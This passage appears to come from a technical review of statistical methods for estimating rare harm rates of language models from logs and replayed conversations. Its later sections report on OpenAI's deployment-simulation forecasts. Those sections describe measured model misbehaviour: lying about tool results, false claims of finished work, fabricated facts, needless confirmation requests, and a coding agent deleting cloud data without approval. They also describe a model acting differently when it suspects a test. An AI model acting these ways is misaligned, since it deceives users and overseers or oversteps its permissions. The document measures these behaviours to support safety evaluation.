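3. Ask at least two people to label every response again without seeing the earlier label, since an apparent jump in harm may be a labelling mistake.
4. Measure the distance within each pair, and compare it with the typical distance between a new response and the old responses that receive its weight.
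5. Run the grader on both members of each pair.

Suppose the team makes 200 edited pairs, each with one harmful and one safe response, and in 180 of them the two responses are closer than a typical match. Similarity then cannot distinguish harmful from harmless responses at the distance the method uses, and weighting the harm labels directly would be unsafe. If the grader labels both responses correctly in 150 of the 180 pairs, its error is zero for both, and the correction may still work. In the other 30, the grader misses the harm or wrongly flags the safe response. The team should read those 30 pairs to see whether the errors share a cause, such as doses written as words.

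Edited pairs are not a random sample of the new model's mistakes, so 30 out of 180 does not estimate the grader's miss rate in use. Finding no bad pairs also does not prove that the errors are smooth, because the new model may make kinds of mistakes the old one never made. The team should therefore make pairs from the new model's own responses too, which requires some new human labels.

### Bounds when overlap is absent

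An analyst can also use records from similar requests instead of similar replies. In *Clustering Context in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Guzmán-Olivares, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) group the contexts and pool the records in each group. The old system then needs to have taken an action at least once in the group, rather than in every context. The estimate is unbiased if an action has the same outcome throughout the group. That condition fails in the earlier example of a rule that blocked the riskiest 5% of requests. Grouping the blocked requests with the answered ones gives an overall harm rate of 0.300% instead of the true 0.535%.

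Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, report a range instead. They estimate the part of the value that has overlap in the usual way and place limits on the rest. With no assumption about the blocked requests, the range is the 0.285% to 5.285% found earlier. Khan and colleagues narrow it by assuming that the chance of harm from an action changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between contexts. For a blocked request $x$ and answered requests $x_j$ with predicted harm $\hat h(x_j)$, the limits are

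$$\max_j\big[\hat h(x_j)-L\,\mathrm{dist}(x,x_j)\big]\;\le\;h(x)\;\le\;\min_j\big[\hat h(x_j)+L\,\mathrm{dist}(x,x_j)\big],$$

and the analyst cuts them off at 0 and 1. The smoothness here concerns similar *requests*, whereas OTROPE compares requests and responses together.

Suppose every blocked request is 0.2 away from the nearest answered one, and the predicted harm is 0.3% for every answered request. The harm rate for a blocked request can then be at most 0.3% plus $0.2L$.

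| Assumed $L$ | Highest harm rate for blocked requests | Range for the overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.300% only |
| 0.05 | 1.3% | 0.285% to 0.350% |
| 0.25 | 5.3% | 0.285% to 0.550% |
| 1 | 20.3% | 0.285% to 1.300% |
| 5 or more | 100% | 0.285% to 5.285% |

Every row uses the same log, so the width of the range depends only on the assumed $L$. The range includes the true rate of 0.535% only if $L$ is at least 0.235.

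The team cannot determine from the log which row to use. Khan and colleagues note that the steepest change among the answered requests gives only a lower limit on $L$, because the outcome may change faster where there are no data. In this example, the predicted harm is constant among answered requests, so that lower limit is zero. A safety rule makes the problem worse because its designers probably placed it where they expected the risk to jump.

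Finding even the lower limit can take a large sample. In a test on a standard classification dataset, Khan and colleagues checked whether the outcome model fitted to each sample was smooth enough for several values of $L$. At $L=2$, it was smooth enough in 99.5% of samples of 5,000 records, but in only 10.6% of samples of 10,000. The assumption that $L=2$ was therefore probably false, but a team with only 5,000 records would have had little reason to doubt it.

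Khan and colleagues recommend starting from the decision instead of choosing $L$ in advance. Suppose the team will release the new service only if its harm rate is below 0.6%. The harm rate among blocked requests must then be below 6.3%, which follows from the assumption only if $L$ is below 0.30. The team can then ask people who know the blocked topics whether risk could rise by six percentage points between an answered request and a blocked one at that distance. Risk could easily rise that much between an ordinary question about medicines and a nearby question about an overdose.

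The method gave useful ranges on a log from Yahoo's front page. The log described each user with five numbers, and the old policy never showed certain news articles to some users. With $L=1$, the ranges were 74% to 92% narrower than without a smoothness assumption, depending on how many users lacked overlap. The method is less suited to free text. Khan and colleagues warn that most points in a space with very many dimensions are far apart, which makes the limits loose. With $L=1$, the harm rate can rise by 86 percentage points over a distance of 0.86. The team can shorten the distances by describing requests with a few features, such as the topic and a risk score, but then it must assume that requests with similar features carry similar risks.

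## Error bars and upper limits when harm is rare

A team that will release a system only if its harm rate is below 0.1% needs an *upper limit*, a figure that the true rate is unlikely to exceed. An estimate below 0.1% is not enough, because the true rate could still be above it. A 95% upper limit comes from a method that sets the limit below the true rate in at most 5% of logs. The usual error bars do not provide such a limit when there are few or no harmful matches.

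### No harm among the matches

Suppose a log holds a million conversations, and the old system randomly chose 0.1% of them to hand off to a human. None of the 1,000 handoffs led to harm. For a new system that always hands off, the strict-match estimate of the harm rate is zero. Its standard error is also zero, because it is calculated from the spread of the weighted outcomes, which are all zero. The usual 95% upper limit, the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, is therefore zero.

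A better method is to find the highest harm rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no harm in the log. If handoffs do harm at a rate $h$, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 is $(1-h)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% at $h=0.30\%$, so the upper limit is 0.3%. For $m$ equally weighted, harmless matches, the limit is about $3/m$. A limit of 0.1% therefore requires 3,000 harmless matches, or three million records at this match rate. One observed harm raises the limit to $4.7/m$, and two raise it to $6.3/m$.

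Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, had this problem with a coding model that they had trained to produce a security flaw less often. Two thousand runs typically contained no failures, either before or after the training, so they could not tell from those runs whether the training had helped. Finding out by direct counting took a few hundred thousand runs. When the data cannot support the target, *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) recommends reporting the weakest defensible upper bound instead. Here that means reporting 0.3%, even if the release rule requires 0.1%.

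The $3/m$ rule fails when the weights are unequal. In the earlier example with acute crises, about 9,500 handoffs came from ordinary conversations and only 50 from crises. If none had led to harm, the rule would give a limit of 0.03%. But if 5.8% of crisis handoffs were harmful, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no harm in 50 of them. Crises are 5% of the traffic, so those harms alone would make the overall rate 0.29%.

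A safe limit for unequal weights uses the largest possible weight, $W$. Since $H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[wy]\le W\Pr(wy>0)$, each record has a chance of at least $H(\pi)/W$ of being a harmful match. The chance that $n$ independent records contain none is then at most $(1-H(\pi)/W)^n$, which gives

$$H(\pi)\;\le\;W\big(1-0.05^{1/n}\big)\approx\frac{3W}{n}.$$

With $W=100$ and 100,000 records, as in the crisis example, the limit is 0.3%. The formula requires overlap.

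### Intervals that shrink without new evidence

Giving non-matching records partial weight can make this log look far more informative than it is. Suppose the 999,000 full answers did harm 2% of the time, and the team gives them a 5% share of the weight. The unnormalised estimate is then 0.1%, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.099% to 0.101%. The interval is narrow because the log gives a precise estimate of the harm from full answers. But the log contains no harmful handoffs, and their true harm rate could be anything from zero to about 0.3%.

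The interval describes the average that the estimator settles on, which differs from the new system's harm rate by the bias. To correct it, the team has to state a limit on that bias. Let $\theta$ be the estimator's average over repeated logs, $U$ a valid 95% upper limit for $\theta$, and $B$ the most by which the method could understate harm, so that $H(\pi)\le\theta+B$. Then

$$\Pr\big(H(\pi)\le U+B\big)\;\ge\;\Pr(\theta\le U)\;\ge\;95\%.$$

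For example, a team might weight replies by similarity of meaning and get an upper limit $U$ of 0.08%. If it can only defend the claim that matched replies differ in harm by at most $B$ = 0.05 percentage points on average, the limit rises to 0.13%, and the system fails a 0.1% rule. More logs reduce the random error in $U$ but do not change $B$. The team should choose $B$ before it sees the result and report it next to the limit.

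For generalized compatibility weighting with a constant $\varepsilon$, the upper limit requires no extra assumption about bias. The estimator converges to $(1-\varepsilon)H(\pi)+\varepsilon h_0$, and the other actions' harm rate $h_0$ cannot be negative, so $U/(1-\varepsilon)$ is a valid upper limit on $H(\pi)$. In the example, an upper limit that allows for unseen harm from handoffs is $0.95\times0.3\%+0.05\times2\%=0.385\%$, and dividing by 0.95 gives 0.41%.

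### Clipping lowers a harm estimate

Analysts often clip large weights to stop a few records from dominating. Harm labels are 0 or 1, so replacing each weight with the smaller of $w_i$ and a cap $c$ can never increase a term of the sum:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\min(w_i,c)\,y_i\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,y_i .$$

Clipping the weights at a cap $c$ never raises the estimate in any log. With overlap and correct probabilities, the clipped estimate falls below the true harm rate by $\mathbb{E}[\max(w-c,0)\,y]$ on average, and the general bias formula of Su and colleagues gives the same result. In the crisis example, ordinary handoffs have a weight of 10 and crisis handoffs a weight of 100, so a cap of 20 removes four-fifths of the crisis contribution and lowers the expected estimate from 0.675% to 0.515%. If the team divides by the sum of the clipped weights, the estimate can be too high or too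 low, depending on whether the records with large weights are more or less harmful than the rest.

When the outcome is a reward, an estimate that is too low is cautious. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses this to compute a lower limit on a new policy's reward. It caps the largest weighted returns because this can only reduce the average. Missing support also reduces the average, so the limit remains valid without overlap. But if a team enters harm labels in place of rewards, the same procedure returns a lower limit on harm, which cannot show that a system is safe.

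The remedy is to weight the safe outcomes, $1-y_i$, instead of the harms, $y_i$. A lower limit $L$ on the new system's safe rate gives an upper limit of $1-L$ on its harm rate. Clipping and missing support both lower the estimated safe rate, so they now raise the limit on harm. In the earlier example of a rule that blocked 5% of requests, the weighted safe rate is $0.95\times99.7\%=94.715\%$. The remaining 5.285% is the harm rate if every blocked request would lead to harm. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022) call this substitution the "mirroring trick" in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*.

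Mirroring can require far more data. In the original handoff example, with 100,000 conversations and a 10% chance of a handoff, the standard error is 0.07 percentage points for the weighted harm rate and 0.95 for the weighted safe rate. The two rates add up to the average weight, which varies by chance. If the log happens to contain 9,800 handoffs instead of 10,000, the average weight is 0.98, and the safe-side calculation counts the missing 2% as harm.

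*Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (Bourigault and Bourigault, 2026) measured this loss of precision for programs that route requests between language models, where a bad outcome was a request that exceeded a budget. To show that at most 5% of requests did so, one standard method needed about 1,900 records when applied to the bad outcomes and 26,700 when applied to the good ones. For a 1% limit, it needed 8,600 records in the first case, and 300,000 were not enough in the second. A team that keeps the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares over all records can recover the more precise limit from the totals for good outcomes.

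The choice therefore depends on overlap. If the team knows from the old system's code that it could take every relevant action, the team can bound the harm without clipping. If the team knows that the old system could never take the new action in 5% of cases, it can bound the harm in the remaining cases and add five percentage points to that bound.

### One-sided limits for weighted data

Thomas and colleagues showed how much the choice of formula matters, using 100,000 logged runs of a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley. The weighted returns averaged 0.191. The largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was about 2.5 billion. Two standard formulas that depend on the largest possible value gave 95% lower limits of −129,703 and −5,831,000 for a quantity that cannot be negative. Their own method, which picks a cut-off using a twentieth of the data and calculates the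 limit from the rest, gave 0.154.

If the largest possible weight is modest, simpler formulas work well. Bourigault and Bourigault use one that applies directly to harms. For a single new system and a single type of harm, the 95% upper limit is

$$U=\hat H+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\,\ell}{n}}+\frac{7W\ell}{3(n-1)},\qquad \ell=\ln\frac{2}{0.05}\approx3.69,$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes $w_iy_i$. The middle term reflects the variation in the log, and the last one allows for rare records with large weights that the log may have missed. The guarantee assumes independent records, correct logging probabilities, overlap, and a maximum weight $W$ that the team knows in advance. The contexts, and the outcomes of each action, must stay the same under the new system. The team must also have fixed the new system without using this log.

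In the handoff example with 50 harms, $W=10$ and $\hat\sigma^2\approx0.05$, so the limit is

$$0.50\%+0.19\%+0.09\%=0.78\%.$$

The table compares it with the usual formula and with a limit based on the number of harmful matches. That limit is valid here because all matches have the same weight.

| Method | 1,000 matches in a million records, no harms | 10,000 matches in 100,000 records, 50 harms |
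|---|---|---|
| Estimate plus 1.645 standard errors | 0% | 0.62% |
| Limit from the count of harms | 0.30% | 0.63% |
| Formula with the largest weight | 0.86% | 0.78% |

With 50 harms, all three methods show that the new system is safer than the old one, whose harm rate was 1.85%. The usual formula is useless when there are no harms, and the general formula then gives an upper limit almost three times the one based on the count, because it also allows for unequal weights.

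These limits apply to an analysis that the team runs once. If the team recalculates the limit every night and releases the system the first time the limit falls below 0.1%, the chance of a wrong release can exceed 5%. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, construct limits that stay valid however often the team checks. They imagine a sceptic who starts with one unit of money and bets, record by record, against a proposed value of the new policy. If the value is correct, the sceptic has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the team can reject any value for which the sceptic reaches 20. The sceptic also bets on the weights averaging 1, which is information that simple mirroring does not use.

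Waudby-Smith and colleagues extended these limits to cases where the maximum weight is unknown. In their example, most weights in a trial are about 5, but a small high-risk group has weights of 1,000. A formula based on the maximum would use 1,000 for everyone, while their formula adapts to the variation in the data. For self-normalised estimates, *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) provides a lower limit on a policy's value, so a team would again have to enter safe outcomes to get an upper limit on harm.

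### Repeated users and multiple tests

Conversations with the same user are not independent, because someone in crisis may return every night for a week. If the 50 harms in the handoff example came from ten users with five each, the relative error would be about 32% instead of 14%. A team can allow for this by resampling users instead of conversations:

1. Draw users at random from the log, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original.
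2. Keep every conversation of each drawn user, with its weight, and recalculate the harm rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the value that 95% of the results fall below.

If harms cluster only within conversations, the team can resample whole conversations instead. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the same approach for pairs of comments on scientific papers, resampling the 82 papers 10,000 times.

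Resampling cannot help when the log contains no harmful match, because every new sample will also contain none. The team then has to count independent users. Suppose the 1,000 harmless handoffs came from 200 users with five each. If each user's handoffs always end the same way, the log contains only 200 independent observations, and the upper limit is 1.5% instead of 0.3%.

The more categories of harm a team tests, the more likely it is that at least one upper limit is too low. With 20 independent categories and a 95% limit for each, the chance is 64% ($1-0.95^{20}$). To be 95% confident in all 20 limits, the team can use a 99.75% limit for each. With 1,000 harmless matches, that raises each limit from 0.3% to 0.6%. Testing 100 categories would raise it only to about 0.76%.

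A release rule that requires *every* category to pass does not need this correction. If a category is truly above its threshold, the system can be released only if that category's test wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time. The correction is needed when the team claims that all the limits hold at once, or when it tests several candidate models and releases one that passes. In a simulation by Bourigault and Bourigault, a rule that did not account for the search over candidates wrongly approved one about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate.

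### Errors by the grader

All of these limits assume that the harm labels are correct. *The Honest Quorum Problem* notes that such intervals account only for sampling error, and that systematic labelling errors need a separate assumption or a sensitivity analysis. When Landesberg and Narayan calculated ordinary 95% intervals from a language model's uncorrected scores, the intervals contained the true value in none of 50 runs.

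Let $r$ be the share of harmful responses that the grader flags and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. The expected share of flagged responses is

$$q=r\,h+f\,(1-h).$$

If the true rate is 0.01% and the grader catches every harm but has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, then the flagged share $q$ is about 0.11%, eleven times the true rate, and about ten of every eleven flags are wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of what users see. The team chooses the model's instructions mainly to reduce false positives, while requiring it to catch enough violations.

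Solving the equation for $h$ gives the standard correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$\hat h=\frac{\hat q-\hat f}{\hat r-\hat f}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for language-model graders. It would recover the true harm rate of 0.01% if the grader's error rates were known exactly, but a team has to estimate them by comparing the grader with human labels. Suppose people check 10,000 harmless responses and find that the grader flagged ten. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate $f$ is then roughly 0.04% to 0.16%, so the corrected harm rate could be anything from −0.05% to 0.07%. Reducing the standard error of $f$ to half the true harm rate would take about 400,000 human labels.

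Dividing by $r-f$ can make the correction even less stable. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the variance grows with the inverse square of $r-f$, so using a grader that catches a fifth of the harm multiplies other errors by about five. The team also has to measure both error rates on the new model's responses, since they can differ between models. It can include this uncertainty in the interval by resampling the human-labelled responses together with the users.

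For rare harm, having people read every flagged response is often cheaper. A million responses at the rates above would produce about 1,100 flags, of which 100 would be correct. In a weighted log, the team needs to read only the flags on records with a positive weight and should start with the largest weights. With 1,000 matches and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false flag is 63%, and each false flag adds 0.1 percentage points to the estimate.

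Reviewing the flagged responses does not reveal harms that the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examined a language-model grader for agents that handle transactions, concludes that a measured rate of 0% cannot set an upper limit on the true rate without independent human data. If the team knows that its grader catches at least a share $r$ of harmful responses, it can divide the upper limit on the flag rate by $r$. With no flags in 1,000 matches and a grader that catches a fifth of harmful responses, the upper limit on the harm rate is 1.5% instead of 0.3%.

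### Sampling designed for rare harms

The weights in a log depend on what the old system did. A team that can run the new model can instead choose how to sample, so that harmful responses are common and have small weights. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to estimate how often a model responds harmfully to a given request. They sampled from an altered version of the model that produces harmful responses more often, then used importance weights to estimate the original model's rate. Their estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate some rates around 0.01%.

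An idealised example shows how an altered model can reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose the true harm rate is 0.01%, and the altered model makes every harmful response 1,000 times as likely.

| Source of data | Weight of a harmful record | Records needed for 100 expected harms |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the altered model | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Samples from the real model | 1 | 1 million |
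| Old log in which 0.1% of records match | 1,000 | 1 billion |

In practice, the altered model makes some harmful responses much more likely and others hardly more likely, which makes the weights uneven and reduces the savings. It may also miss a type of harm entirely. Reichherzer and colleagues found that reweighting worked well when the failure was a single short expression, but was sometimes far off for longer programs that could fail in several ways. They also estimated rare rates by extrapolating from versions of the model that failed more often. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates.

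Mixing in samples from the real model provides some protection, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does when it searches for rare errors. If a tenth of the samples come from the real model, no weight can exceed 10. But if 1,000 samples from this mixture contain no harm, the safe upper limit on the harm rate is $3\times10/1{,}000=3\%$, ten times the limit from 1,000 ordinary samples. The limit is this high because the altered model may never produce the harm in question, in which case only the 100 or so samples from the real model count as evidence.

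To get a harm rate for its service, a team would also need to average the estimates for individual requests over its real traffic. Angell and colleagues used fixed sets of requests with single replies, and found that rewording a request without any intent to trick the model could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the grader's errors carry over into its estimates.

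A team can apply the same principle when choosing which responses to have people label. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues are more likely to pick content for labelling if many users saw it or an existing classifier scores it as risky, and they then weight the labels to correct for the uneven selection. Every item has some chance of being picked, even if the classifier scores it as safe. This method would find more of the harmful matches in a chat log for the same number of labels, but it could not add matches that the old system never produced.

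## Running the new model on old conversations instead

When a grader can judge harm from the text alone, a team can replay the prefixes of logged conversations with the new model instead of reweighting the old model's responses. For prefixes $x_1,\dots,x_n$, new responses $a_i'$ and a grader $g$ that returns 1 for harm, the estimate is

$$\hat H_{\text{replay}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g(x_i,a_i'),\qquad a_i'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_i).$$

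Every record counts once, so for a rare harm the variance is about $h/n$, compared with $h/(pn)$ for strict matching. If the old system took the new action 10% of the time, replaying 10,000 prefixes is about as precise as reweighting a log of 100,000 records.

Replay also needs no overlap between the two models' actions. In the earlier example of a rule that blocked 5% of requests, the log held those requests but no answers to them. The team could generate the missing answers and would get the true rate of 0.535% on average. Replay does require that the old contexts resemble the new ones and that the test software behaves like the real service.

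### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues call this method *deployment simulation*. They sampled user messages uniformly from ChatGPT conversations, deleted everything after each sampled message, and had the next model respond. Their data came from about 200,000 conversations each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

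The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing facts or lying about the results of a tool. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before they looked at the real results, although they had improved the software after the model's release.

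Williams and colleagues compared replay with *challenging prompts*, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods applied to 13 cases in which a category's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the six errors with challenging prompts were ties on extremism, where neither model had given any unsafe answers. These ties still missed real changes, but excluding them narrows the gap to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10. When they included the categories that had no challenging prompts, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

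Predicting the rate itself is harder. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecasts correlated at 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, equivalent to forecasting 15 or 6.7 when the true figure is 10.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks. GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 responses across categories, so any method that ranks the categories roughly correctly will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates have a correlation of 0.88 with the forecasts and 0.87 with the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

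### The old model's rate as a forecast

If a team gives every logged record full weight, its estimate is the old model's harm rate. Giving non-matching records partial weight moves the estimate towards that rate. The most relevant evidence on how much weight these records deserve is therefore how well the old model's rate predicts the new model's.

For GPT-5.4, the planned test found no evidence that replay was better than the old rate overall ($p=0.66$), and the median error, calculated from the published figures, is a factor of 1.5 for both. The test scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of cases, so the most common misbehaviours had the most influence. Replay would have had the better average score if the test had excluded fabricated facts, one of those common misbehaviours. Williams and colleagues had at first recorded GPT-5.2's rate for that category as 74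 per 100,000 instead of 268, which made the old rate look like a worse forecast than it was.

The averages conceal large differences between categories, as these rates per 100,000 responses show.

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
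| False claims of finished work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Lying about tools became three times as common, and replay predicted the increase almost exactly. Giving GPT-5.2's results half the weight would have produced an estimate of about 136, even with no other error.

As reported earlier, replay won in 8 of the 11 categories with larger changes, but it won in only 3 of the 9 that changed by a factor of less than 1.5. Both comparisons select categories by how much the rate turned out to change, though, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly where the rate changed.

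The team can see in advance where the replay forecast differs from the old rate. In the published figures, the two differ by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. Replay was closer to the new model's actual rate in four of them, and the old rate was closer in the other four. At least one of replay's four failures came from a fault in the test environment. Eight categories are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason to investigate a large forecast change before acting on it.

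### Old prefixes and unrealistic test environments

The largest error was in *calculator hacking*, where a model uses its browser tool as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low. After the release, Williams and colleagues looked for the cause by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Write $r(5.4\to5.2)$ for the rate when GPT-5.4 responds to prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, and $r(5.4)$ for its real rate. The error is then the product of two ratios:

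$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The first ratio is the *prefix error*, since the model and the test software are the same and only the conversations differ. The second is the *environment error*, which comes from differences between the test software and the real service. The two errors can partly cancel out, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that both are small.

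With a perfect test environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore have caused at least an eightfold error. Williams and colleagues suspect that environment errors came mainly from generating responses with different software from the live service, which they have since fixed.

They found it somewhat surprising that the old prefixes mattered less, but we might expect this because changing the prefixes changes only how common each kind of conversation is. If no kind becomes more than $k$ times as common or as rare, the overall rate cannot change by more than a factor of $k$. For old prefixes alone to cause a 21-fold error, some kinds of conversation would have to become at least 21 times as common between one release and the next. But a fault in the environment can change the model's behaviour in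 every conversation at once. For example, if the browser doesn't work, the model cannot misuse it in any conversation.

Much older prefixes reduce accuracy. Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time. Outside researchers, who have no private logs, can still learn something from such data. But all these tests compared successive versions of one product, and Williams and colleagues warn that the results may not hold if a new model gains substantially different abilities.

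A team can check for environment error before release by replaying the old model on its own prefixes and comparing the result with its logged rate. It could also try to correct the forecast by multiplying the old model's real rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's. This assumes that the environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor. Across the nine categories of disallowed content with suitable published figures, the correction improves the forecast for GPT-5.4 in four, worsens it in four and barely changes it in one. Replaying the old model is therefore more useful for finding faults than for correcting the forecast.

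### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts in its *system cards*, the safety reports it issues with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) based its forecasts on conversations with GPT-5.4 and acknowledged that the replayed rates were sometimes significantly biased relative to the real ones. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) called a fair check of the GPT-5.5 forecasts infeasible because OpenAI had changed its software so much between the two releases.

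That card reports a narrower test, in which GPT-5.5 responded to prefixes from its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deceptive and other misaligned behaviour. These figures measure only the environment error. The card also forecasts that disallowed sexual content will rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release. It uses a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so if 20 categories had no real change, up to two would appear significant on average.

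Replay suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent, would more often than GPT-5.5 take actions that a reasonable user would not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' use of the model. However, some of the prefixes came from employees' work with a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this was an easier test than forecasting from the old model's logs alone.

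OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two models on 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are independent, a 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%.

GPT-6 Astra may have behaved better because it suspected a test. Its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model voiced such awareness, the reduction was still about 57%. That is somewhat reassuring, but the models may have had suspicions they didn't voice. The problem seems smaller in ordinary chat. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of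 replayed ones as tests, compared with almost all traditional evaluations.

### What a single regenerated response leaves out

Replay stops after one response, so it misses what the user would do next. In the earlier example, the old model refused every question about drug doses, so the log contains no follow-up questions. Suppose the new model answers 10,000 of these users, and 1% of its answers are harmful. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 then ask how to exceed the dose, and 5% of the replies are harmful. Replay would find the 100 harmful first answers but none of the 150 later ones.

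Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in early experiments. But their graders labelled one response at a time, so the result may not apply to harms that build up over a conversation.

Tests with simulated users can also show a decline in safety that doesn't appear with real users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the August update, describes long conversations with simulated users that OpenAI designed to be difficult. The share of safe responses about self-harm fell from 96.7% with the previous model to 90.1% with the updated GPT-5.6 Sol, but experiments with real users found no increase in undesirable responses. The simulated conversations aren't meant to estimate the harm rate in normal use.

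#### Tools and effects in the world

Agents that use tools are harder to replay, since an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm the team wants to predict. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' replies, and tested this simulator on about 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. A third model saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean the model could not tell them apart. The rate for GPT-6 Astra was 42.6%.

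A realistic tool reply can still be wrong, so a team should also check whether the old agent misbehaves as often in simulation as it did in reality. Williams and colleagues found similar rates for GPT-5.4. They note that the original session is less useful when the new model takes a very different path. Overlap between the two models' behavior still matters, because the simulator has the least information about situations the old agent never reached.

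Effects outside the session, such as whether anyone needed a deleted file, still require logged outcomes or a live experiment.

### Combining logs with new responses

Replay can show how often the new model would take each kind of action, while the log shows what followed when the old system took it. With a few classes of action $c$, the combined estimate is

$$\hat H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_c \hat\pi(c\mid x_i)\,\hat h(x_i,c).$$

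The replayed responses provide $\hat\pi$, and the logged outcomes provide $\hat h$. In the handoff example, suppose the team doesn't know how often a revised model would hand users to a human. It replays 10,000 prefixes and counts 6,000 handoffs. With logged harm rates of 0.5% for handoffs and 2% for full answers, the estimated harm rate is 1.1%. If the new model hands off risky conversations more often than others, the team must do the calculation separately for each level of risk. The estimate still assumes that the new model's answers are as harmful as the old model's.

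#### Calibrating a grader with old labels

When human labels are expensive, a team can use the labels it already has on old responses to improve an automatic grader, then apply the grader to new responses. Landesberg and Narayan do this in three steps:

1. Collect cheap scores for many responses and reliable labels for a small share of the old model's.
2. Fit a function $f$ that converts a score into the expected label. The function can never fall as the score rises, and its average must match the average label. A second version also adjusts for features such as length.
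3. Score the new model's responses, convert the scores with $f$, and average them.

The test used the five policies and 4,961 prompts described earlier, with GPT-5's scores as the reliable labels. With labels on 5% of responses, about 250, the method ordered 99% of pairs of policies correctly. The earlier figure of about 94% was across all settings, including those with smaller samples.

The method cost 14 times less than labelling every response, because it used one calibration for all five policies. A cheap score cost 1 unit and a reliable label cost 16, so full labelling would have cost $5\times16=80$ units per prompt. Five cheap scores plus labels for 5% of one policy's responses cost $5+0.05\times16=5.8$ units. With 5% labelled, uncertainty in the calibration caused about 90% of the variance, so adding labels would have improved precision far more than adding responses.

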